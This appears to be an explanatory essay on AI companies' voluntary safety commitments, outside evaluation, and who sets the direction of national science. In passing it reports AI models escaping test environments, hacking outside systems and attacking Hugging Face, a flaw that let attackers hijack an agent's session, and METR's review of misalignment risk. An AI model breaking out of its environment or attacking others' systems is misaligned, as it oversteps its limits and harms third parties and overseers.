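In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the models' weights from theft and report publicly on safety.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, giving one point if they found evidence that the company had met it and none otherwise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

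The researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and silence about security may be sensible because details could help a thief. Some of the companies also barely develop models and may have had few weights to protect. But a company could score a point by describing a practice that no outsider had checked. Even a high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did, because OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models anyway.

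The study therefore measures how much the public could find out about companies' behavior, not how well they behaved. But if nobody can tell whether a company protects its model weights, it has little to lose by breaking its promise to do so.

The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any yet released, so a company whose models lagged behind the best could have kept its word by doing nothing. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend defining exactly what counts as fulfilling future commitments, tailoring them to each company's business, and letting the public check them, for example through a report six months later.

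The next major set of promises was more precise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before another summit in February 2025. Each framework would define intolerable levels of risk, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those levels. Because there was a deadline, it was easy to see that several companies had missed it and that xAI had published only a draft.

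Other breaches were harder to establish. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing the model Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. The company said it was honouring its commitments. No court or regulator was responsible for deciding who was right.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. It pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and to pause development if the safeguards fell behind. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that Amodei hoped the policy would press competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies.

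On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. According to PC Gamer, the company argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the two-company example, Kaplan's company breaks its promise because it expects its rival to do the same. Anthropic's argument is about safety as well as profit, since a company that falls behind may lose its influence on how others build AI. That may be true, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and people who relied on the pledge couldn't know how much competition would lead the company to withdraw it.

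*The pause Anthropic deleted* says the company will now pause only if its own leaders decide that it is ahead in the race and the danger is material. The new policy also commits Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, which can't block a release whatever they find. Supporters think people write more honestly when a bad finding doesn't stop a product. The policy gives outsiders more information but removes the commitment to act on it.

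Anthropic had changed its promises before. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had dropped an earlier one with little notice. The change in February was much more public, but Anthropic still raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public nine months later. A company that rewrites a promise before it has to act on it hasn't strictly broken the promise, but the public still loses the protection.

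### The pause on releases in November 2026

Anthropic then slowed down although no rule required it to. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei said the company had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if needed.

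The essay also announced a pause on releases to the general public. Press accounts of its scope differ. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on new advanced models, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says it covers some frontier models, until Anthropic is better at detecting and preventing misuse. The narrower description fits better with the fact that Anthropic had released new versions of its best models in the preceding months. In either case, existing products stay on sale and smaller internal research projects continue.

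Anthropic probably gave up a lot to take these steps. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have been rewarding caution, or they may have thought the delay would do little financial harm, and one day's trading isn't enough to tell which.

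OpenAI slowed down too. It had paused training of its newest model for a little over two weeks before a limited release, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold in September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Companies can evidently be cautious at the same time without a law, but these two chose different delays for different reasons, and neither could make the other keep to its delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the earlier pauses as a first step. He told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

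Anthropic also requires less of itself than it wants the law to require of everyone. It will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, while Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead if it waited 90 days and its competitors didn't, whereas a law would delay them all.

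### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's AI bill in the Senate. Its text fills one page. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and commits each of them to four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

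1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that it does not hack into systems.
2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the auditors and the internal teams, and to make sure problems are fixed.

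The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but said they would take the steps regardless.

Some of these assurances address real failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three of the companies had recently disclosed that models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have taken those warnings more seriously.

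However, the accord leaves the most important judgements to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a single method of testing. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord does not require the company to publish their findings. It also does not specify what should happen to a model whose problems the company can't fix. A company could put all four layers in place, learn that a model is dangerous and still decide for itself whether to release it.

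Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues companies for deceiving consumers. Still, he could punish a company informally, for example by withholding government contracts, and his administration's treatment of Anthropic shows that it is willing to. The accord may therefore have more force than its text suggests, but only when the president chooses to enforce it, and he might overlook a friendly company's breach.

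In December the White House task force on AI said the companies should have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December, and controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines. Journalists will at least be able to ask each company in February who sits on its committee, but it will be much harder to find out whether the committee does anything.

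### Ten principles at Buckingham Palace

The Dumfries House Principles are even vaguer. King Charles III launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, three months after he gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, developed the ten principles in confidential discussions with companies, officials and academics, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) quotes the launch statement as saying that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system".

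Sources disagree about whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) says that the companies helped draft the principles but none formally signed. It adds that royal sources treat the companies' part in the drafting and presence at the reception as signs of support. The principles have no reporting requirement, so no company has to show that it follows them.

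One principle would be demanding if governments and companies followed it, because it requires people to make any decision to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty, and doesn't let them approve a machine's choice as a formality. Another states that "technical power confers no right to govern". Lazar and Pascal would agree, but so could a chief executive who planned to build AGI next year and didn't consider that governing. The second principle is so general that it is difficult to break, so a company tells the public very little by accepting it.

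The document leaves the firmest limits to governments. Red lines on biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems would need an international agreement, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes world leaders will ratify a wider agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles, but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not keep deciding alone what happened. He thinks the main value of the principles may be that the companies' own warnings push governments to act.

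They also did little to involve the public. An unelected monarch convened the talks, a charity ran them in private, and most people learned what was in the principles only once they were finished.

### Letting outsiders check

Companies can make their promises more credible by allowing outside inspection. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the federal testing centre now called CAISI access to major models before and after release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

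In that case OpenAI wanted to know about the problem, because a flaw that endangers customers is bad for business. Voluntary testing is less dependable when a finding would delay a profitable model, since the company can dispute the result or stop participating. But the government doesn't always rely on cooperation. It ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release in June 2026, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

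A newer idea is to put evaluators inside the companies. Government testers mostly examine a model, but embedded evaluators can also watch how a company trains its models and whether staff follow the company's own rules. Amodei promised in September to give outsiders access like an employee's, and wrote that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as The Indian Express quoted him. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. In this case, one company's pledge did draw a matching one from its main rival, as in the better outcome of the assurance game.

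Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six people from METR have such access, and compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four outside organisations, including METR, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Writing on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz called the original promise excellent but said it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and inconvenient.

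The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect because they work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its views. The company that gives METR access could withdraw it, though doing so after a critical report would look bad.

METR has shown that outsiders can publicly criticize an AI company. In an August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In its October review of that part of the report, METR tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling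 out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These led it to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR unflattering evidence, but the arrangement would not have obliged the company to stop if METR had concluded that the risk was high.

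### Whether promises bring laws closer or delay them

Supporters of voluntary assurances argue that they can start early. A company can adopt a new test next week, long before Congress could require it. Companies can also try several ideas before a legislature picks one. If embedded evaluators spend most of their time waiting for permission to see documents, Congress can learn from that before requiring every developer to accept them.

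Promises can also outlast the government that asked for them. Wang and colleagues note that the companies' 2023 commitments to the White House remained after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Voluntary practices sometimes become law. Companies were publishing safety frameworks before California required them, and legislators could point to those frameworks to show that the requirement was practical.

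Critics reply that a voluntary promise can keep a law from being passed. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said of the September accord that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If enough legislators agree with Sacks, companies will have avoided regulation with a one-page document. Alex Pascal, who wants AGI to require public approval, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harms.

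Members of Congress had put forward stronger bills by December, which suggests that the accord hasn't satisfied them. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The accord may have mattered more to the president, who opposes new legislation and can now offer the accord as an alternative. Since he could veto a bill, having that alternative may be enough to delay one.

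The other complaint is that the company making the promise also judges it. Anthropic decided in February that its pledge to pause no longer made sense, and it will decide in January whether its safety work is good enough to resume training. Both decisions may be right, but a regulator would have had to hear objections to the first and give reasons that a court could review, and voters could at least hold elected officials responsible for the regulator.

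### How a promise gains force

A legislature can turn a promise into a duty by statute. For the September accord, Congress could copy the four layers, require public reports, specify when a company must hold a model back, and set penalties. It could still let companies choose some of the details. The European Union does this with a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies may decline to sign the code, but the duties in the AI Act bind them anyway. Following the code is a recognised way to show compliance.

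Companies may promise less when their safety commitments become legally binding. California made safety frameworks enforceable through SB 53, and Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for that law alongside its own scaling policy. Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Once breaking a promise brings a fine, a company has a reason to promise only what it is sure it can deliver, so the legal document may well be the more modest one.

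Buyers can also use contracts to make assurances enforceable. A pledge on a company's website is usually not a contract, because nobody has given anything in return for it. But a hospital buying an AI system could require in the contract that the supplier test each new version and allow an outside audit, and could sue if the supplier didn't. A government could require the same of all its AI suppliers, and would have more bargaining power than a hospital. However, the parties to a contract can generally agree to change it, and members of the public who aren't parties can rarely enforce it.

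Consumer-protection law can apply even when there is no contract. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. The commission accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public. Facebook settled in 2012 without a fine and accepted a binding order about its future conduct. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. State attorneys general have similar powers under state laws.

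An AI company that advertised independent safety tests and never ran them would be vulnerable to such a case. A company that only said it took safety seriously probably would not be, because courts tend to hold that no reasonable customer relies on vague boasts. Most of the Dumfries House Principles are closer to the second kind of statement.

Anthropic now also has public shareholders, who can sue if it misleads them about facts that affect the value of their shares. They can recover only their own losses, so a broken safety promise matters in such a suit only as far as it affects the share price. People harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence or under other laws, but only after the damage has occurred. They may use a company's promises as evidence of the care it thought reasonable. OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Duball.

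Every route except statute depends on what a company chose to say or sign. If courts strictly enforced voluntary promises, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to make fewer or vaguer ones. A statute can also bind developers that never promised anything.

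## Who sets the direction of national science

A safety law can require companies to test their AI models, but it doesn't determine what they build the models for. The same researchers and computers could automate office work, design weapons or look for a malaria vaccine. The direction of science means which questions researchers pursue, and for whose benefit. It is separate from the level of funding. A government could double its spending on AI without changing the direction if it doubled the size of every project, or it could change the direction without spending more by moving half of the total from medicine to weapons.

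Lazar and Pascal's complaint that nobody asked the public about AGI is partly about the direction of national science. Americans argued at length in the 1940s about who should set that direction.

### Bush and Kilgore

During the Second World War the engineer Vannevar Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid civilian scientists to work on military problems. It spent nearly half a billion dollars on 2,300 contracts, and the universities that received the most were MIT, Caltech, Harvard and Columbia (Blevins 2020, *NSF and postwar US science*). Bush and his critics agreed that the government should keep paying for science in peacetime, but disagreed about who should choose the research.

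Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, introduced bills in 1942, 1943 and 1945 to create a science agency under political control. The agency would fund practical research as well as basic research, which aims to understand something without a particular use in mind. It would also support the social sciences and spread its money around the country. Bush disliked the plan and arranged for President Franklin Roosevelt to ask him for a report on the subject, partly to counter Kilgore, according to *The National Science Foundation*, a history by Mazuzan, the foundation's historian.

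In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) proposed a foundation with about nine unpaid members. The president would choose them for their interest and ability, and they would appoint the director. The foundation would fund universities, but Bush considered it "of the utmost importance" that they keep control of their staff, methods and choice of research. He thought basic research suffered under officials who needed quick results.

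Bush wrote that the foundation must be responsible to the president and Congress, though people often remember him as wanting to keep politics out of science. JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* quotes him telling Congress in 1947 that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people". He and Kilgore both accepted some political accountability, but Kilgore wanted politicians to set practical goals for researchers, while Bush thought it was enough for them to appoint the foundation's members and approve its budget.

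They also disagreed about who should benefit. Kilgore wanted the public to own patents on inventions it had paid for. Bush would normally have let the universities keep them, as long as the government could use the inventions without paying royalties.

Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a bill based on Bush's report on the day it came out. Kilgore reportedly felt "double-crossed" and introduced his own bill the following Monday. Reaching a compromise took nearly five years.

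### Truman's veto

In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to what Bush wanted. The president would appoint 24 part-time members, who had to meet only once a year. They would choose nine members as an executive committee, which had to meet six times a year and would normally appoint the director. President Harry Truman vetoed the bill in August.

In his veto message, Truman objected that the bill would let people who were "essentially private citizens" determine vital national policies and spend large sums of public money (Truman Library, 1947). He said it showed "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes". Under the bill, he could not have dismissed a director who spent the money badly. He would have had to wait for members' terms to end and appoint new ones, who might then choose a different committee, which might choose a different director.

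Truman also saw a conflict of interest, because most members would work for institutions that could apply for the foundation's grants. He thought eminent scientists should advise the government part-time, and full-time officials accountable to the president should make the decisions.

Elected legislators had approved the arrangement, which weakens Truman's argument. The Senate had passed its version of the bill 79 to 8, and a later Congress could have changed the law or cut the foundation's budget. In Robert Dahl's terms, this was delegation rather than guardianship. Truman treated control by the people largely as control by the president, which is reassuring only if the president uses that control well. His complaint about private citizens determining national policy might apply to today's AI companies, but his complaint about public money doesn't, since they mostly spend their investors'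 money.

### The settlement of 1950

Truman signed a new bill on 10 May 1950, creating the National Science Foundation (NSF). The president appointed its full-time director and all 24 members of its part-time board. In a statement published by the Truman Library (1950), Truman said the act had met his objections. Congress settled other disputes with vague wording. For example, the foundation had to avoid "undue concentration" of its money, but its leaders could decide what that meant.

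Kilgore's side won the dispute over the appointment of the director. But the foundation mainly supported basic research at universities and relied on outside scientists to judge proposals, as Bush would have wanted. AEI's *To Reshape Federal Science Funding, Lawmakers Should Look to the Past* therefore finds that Bush shaped the agency despite the president's power over it.

Neither man got an agency that set the direction of American science. Bush had wanted $33.5 million for the first year, but NSF's first budget was $225,000. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission then accounted for 90% of about $1 billion in federal research and development. While politicians argued about how to make one small agency accountable, military needs set the direction of most federal research. The law also required NSF to evaluate other agencies' research programmes, but its first director,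 Alan Waterman, avoided doing so because he expected the agencies to resent it.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher who worked in Britain, made the best-known argument for leaving scientists alone. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he imagines a group of people who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as they can. If they divide up the pieces and work separately, few of the pieces will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group can do no better than that person. They work fastest when they can all see the same puzzle, because each piece they fit shows the others which next steps have become possible.

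His argument about science has the same steps:

1. Each discovery changes which problems are worth trying next, so nobody can plan the whole route in advance.
2. The scientists closest to a problem are the best judges of the next step.
3. Scientists coordinate their work by reading one another's results, much as buyers and sellers respond to prices.
4. So a central authority that chose their problems would bring progress almost to a standstill.

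Polanyi didn't mind whether research money came from taxpayers or private donors, as long as it went to the people and subjects that scientists considered most promising. No scientist can judge all of science, but each can judge some neighbouring fields. He thought these overlapping judgements produced common standards from astronomy to medicine.

Polanyi also thought it was impossible to steer science towards useful results, because nobody can predict them. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity when asked on a BBC programme.

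Polanyi's example also counts against his argument. Einstein could not have planned for the bomb in 1905, but by January 1945 the American government had been directing scientists to build one for years. Applications are hardest to predict at the start of basic research and become easier to predict as a practical goal becomes clear. Polanyi acknowledged that his argument left out industrial and government laboratories, where most frontier AI research takes place. AI companies also have a declared goal and keep many of their methods secret so, unlike his puzzle-solvers, they don't work in sight of one another.

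A more basic objection is that the order of research matters, unlike the order in which people complete a jigsaw. Whether researchers study malaria or black holes matters a great deal to someone with malaria. Polanyi measured the scientific value of a result by its accuracy, its importance to the rest of science and the interest of its subject. None of these criteria includes how many people the result would help. Even if scientists are the best judges of which malaria project will succeed, they may not be the best judges of how much malaria matters.

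Polanyi's historical evidence is also weaker than he thought. In 1945 the committee that distributed government grants to British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. A year later the society recommended seven new schools of research, but hardly anything happened. Polanyi was a chemistry professor at Manchester, and nobody there told him about the recommendation for his subject. He took this as proof that a central authority can't improve on what scientists do spontaneously. But the Royal Society could only make suggestions, so the episode may just show that universities ignore advice that comes without funding.

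Polanyi thought a society could stop a whole branch of science, as the Soviet Union had stopped genetics. A ban on superintelligence is therefore a kind of control he considered possible, though he would probably have expected it to prevent discoveries that nobody could foresee.

### Kitcher's informed citizens

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposes that science is "well-ordered" when researchers pursue the questions that an ideal group of citizens would choose. The group would represent every point of view, including those of foreigners and people not yet born. Scientists would explain what each line of research might achieve. The members would then listen to one another's needs, revise their preferences and try to agree on a list of priorities.

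He wants institutions that would choose roughly the same research projects as the ideal discussion would. He doesn't expect anyone to hold that discussion, since real people would do it badly and at great expense. He opposes putting projects to a popular vote, which he calls "vulgar democracy" and fears would produce a tyranny of the ignorant. He also opposes leaving the choice to scientists alone, or to scientists and their funders, which is how he thinks it works now, according to American Scientist.

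Kitcher's main example is medical research, which he thinks neglects the diseases of poor people. He believes the ideal group would adopt a "fair-share" principle and study each disease in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how easy it is to treat. If two diseases share a $1 billion research budget and one causes 80% of their combined suffering, its fair share is $800 million, even if it currently gets $100 million.

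Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* that nobody can know what Kitcher's ideal group would choose. The group might give priority to the worst-off patients, even if their disease is rare, spend the same on both diseases, or put most of the money into the one that looks easier to cure. Kitcher's description allows any of these choices. Choosing between health, education and cosmology is harder still, because there is no common measure of their value. A real meeting couldn't settle the matter either, since its members would not represent everyone on Earth or understand every field of research.

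In *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, Keren (2013) doubts that Kitcher's ideal would be worth following even if people could work out what it required. He concludes that neither the traditional arguments for democracy nor Kitcher's own arguments support judging science by an imaginary deliberation. For example, voters' power to remove a real government does not extend to a hypothetical group that supposedly speaks for them.

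These objections make it hard to use Kitcher's ideal to plan a whole science budget, but it can still help with easier comparisons. Cristian Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people can recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection looks like. If researchers almost ignored a disease that killed half a million people a year, they would struggle to justify that to any well-informed group. AGI is a harder case, because informed citizens might make it their top research priority if they expected it to cure cancer, but would leave it off their list if they expected it to kill everyone.

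### How a budget sets direction

The US government sets the direction of the research it funds mainly through its annual budget. The president sends Congress a budget request, and committees in both chambers write spending bills, which may give an agency a sum for a broad purpose such as computing research. The agency divides that sum among narrower programmes, invites proposals and chooses among them, usually with advice from outside scientists. If Congress misses its deadline, it generally passes a temporary measure that keeps spending at the previous level, which makes it hard for agencies to start new work.

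Presidents also use executive orders to tell agencies what to favour, and they take advice from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Congress created that office in 1976, but its director works for the president.

Congress still firmly controls total science funding. NSF received about $8.8 billion in each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, but President Trump requested only $4.0 billion for 2027 (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Congress had rejected his slightly lower request for 2026.

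Congress has less control over what the money buys. In 2025 NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants, many of them for work on diversity or misinformation, without waiting for Congress to change the law. That August, Trump ordered agencies to have political appointees review new grants and to treat outside scientists' judgements only as advice. A supporter could defend the order by quoting Truman's veto, since the order gives the final decision to officials whom an elected president can dismiss. Vannevar Bush would have seen it as the political interference he designed his foundation to prevent.

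In Britain, the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires ministers to have regard to the Haldane principle when they fund or direct the main research agency. Under this principle, ministers decide how much to spend and on which broad priorities, while expert reviewers assess the proposals. A minister may therefore set aside £100 million for AI safety, but should not choose which professor gets it. The principle is named after Lord Haldane, whose committee reported on the organisation of government in 1918, though politicians gave the principle its modern form much later.

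That division lets politicians set the priorities, as Kilgore wanted, and scientists award the grants, as Bush wanted. Ministers could still influence who gets grants, because "have regard to" is a weak duty and a minister could define a priority so narrowly that only one laboratory qualified. The principle also applies only to public money, so it does not cover Google DeepMind's work in London.

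### What Congress approved

Trump's administration has used three initiatives to shape the direction of American AI. Each of them started in the executive branch.

The White House published its AI Action Plan, which the president had ordered his advisers to write, in July 2025. It recommended more than 90 actions, including faster permits for data centres, support for openly available models and research into how AI systems work. The public sent in over 10,000 comments beforehand, but Congress did not vote on the plan. Agencies could carry out some of it with their existing powers and money, but other parts needed new funds from Congress.

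The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025, influences what scientists work on. The Energy Department leads it to speed up research by giving scientists shared computers, data and AI tools. In July 2026 it expanded to 20 agencies and 33 "challenges", according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). One challenge is to design weapons components faster, and another is to search decades of data from space. A separate project will look for the root causes of chronic disease. Officials chose these subjects without a vote in Congress.

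Federal agencies together committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described the commitment to a House committee on 22 July. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* notes that the administration had announced it nearly an hour before he appeared. The Defense Department's share included more than $1.3 billion for the following fiscal year, which depends on funding from Congress.

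Congress approved the 2026 budgets that the Energy Department used to launch the Genesis Mission. The administration has since asked for $1.2 billion for the department's new AI and quantum office, largely to build supercomputers, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The two chambers have not agreed on a final figure, and the department's temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said it could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". Congress can shrink the mission or attach conditions to the money, but so far it has mostly reacted to goals that the president's officials chose.

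Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which coordinates federal AI policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be. Under its charter, it will reportedly also consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches.

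The task force has no research budget to distribute and is not a regulator, so it can influence the direction of science only through its advice. But it is led by an intelligence chief, with the Pentagon's technology chief as a vice chair, and may well see AI mainly as a matter of national security. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Presidents generally don't need authorisation from Congress to ask their own officials for advice, but they do need it to turn most of that advice into binding rules for companies.

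| Initiative | Who started it | How it affects direction | What Congress approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | White House advisers, on the president's orders | Recommends priorities to agencies | Did not vote on the plan |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | The president, by executive order | Sets research challenges and provides shared computing | The 2026 budgets used to launch it; the 2027 budget is unsettled |
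| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | The president, by announcement | Advises the president | Did not vote on the task force |

### Federal research and company data centres

Private spending on AI is now much larger than spending on these federal initiatives. The US government spends roughly $200 billion a year on all research and development, about half of it for defence. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend about $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, mostly data centres and the chips in them.

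The four companies' capital spending does not show that they do more than three times as much research as the federal government. Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment that last for years, while a research budget mostly pays for a year's work. Most of the new equipment will also run products for customers, such as chatbots, search engines and online storage. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, uses it for research a tenth of the time and replaces everything in it after five years. Its research then uses about $200 million of the investment each year, or 2% of the $10 billion.

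The companies' research and development budgets are a fairer comparison. Together, the four report spending more than $200 billion a year, about as much as the federal government. Even these figures aren't closely comparable, because a company may count routine work on its shopping website as development, and the federal total includes the development of fighter jets. The companies' total also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power from larger companies.

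Companies still have far more computing power than university researchers. If only a twentieth of the $700 billion went to computers for research, that would be $35 billion, about four times NSF's entire budget. University researchers can have good ideas about AI, but few can afford to test them on the largest models. Companies can afford these tests, and they naturally prefer to study questions whose answers they can sell.

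### Steering a field that somebody else pays for

Fernández Pinto (2015) argues in *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science* that Kitcher's ideal gives limited guidance for commercial science. A government can compare its research budget with what informed citizens might want and move money if the two don't match, but it can't move a company's money in the same way. AI companies have the freedom that Bush wanted for universities, without the duty to answer to the president and Congress that he attached to public funds.

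Congress indirectly pays for some of the private work. A tax law it passed in 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips can save $2.1 billion in tax in the first year, instead of spreading the saving over several years. This made data centres cheaper, and Congress did not ask what the companies would use them for. The public also paid for earlier research that the companies rely on. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Tech Policy Press that NSF had spent decades funding work that helped create modern AI.

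Legislators can also change what is profitable. Drug companies once had little reason to study rare diseases because too few patients would buy the treatments. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offered tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales, and companies have since brought hundreds of drugs for rare diseases to market. Congress could offer similar incentives for AI that helps people do their jobs, or for research on controlling advanced systems. It would have to define the goal carefully, since companies would relabel existing projects to claim the credit.

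A legislature can close off a line of private research more easily than it can open one. A law could forbid companies to let AI systems design their successors, and the companies would probably move their researchers to something else. But a legislature cannot simply order a company to discover a malaria vaccine, and if the work won't make money, somebody has to pay for it.

Lazar and Pascal propose a well-funded public developer, which could pursue questions that companies neglect and would give the government some experts of its own. But the developer would need computers on something like the companies' scale, and the $1.2 billion that both chambers have just refused the Energy Department is less than 0.2% of what the four companies expect to invest this year.

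## How democracies have handled earlier transformative technologies

Congress has struggled both to pay for an alternative to the AI companies and to pass a law restraining them. But Lazar and Pascal think the history of human cloning shows that representative democracy can govern a transformative technology, meaning one that changes an economy, a military balance or a way of life on a large scale. Cloning is one of the easier cases. Elected governments also had to deal with the atomic bomb, supersonic airliners, gene splicing and genetically modified crops, and how well they did depended largely on what they knew and whether they had a practical way to refuse the technology.

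### The atomic bomb

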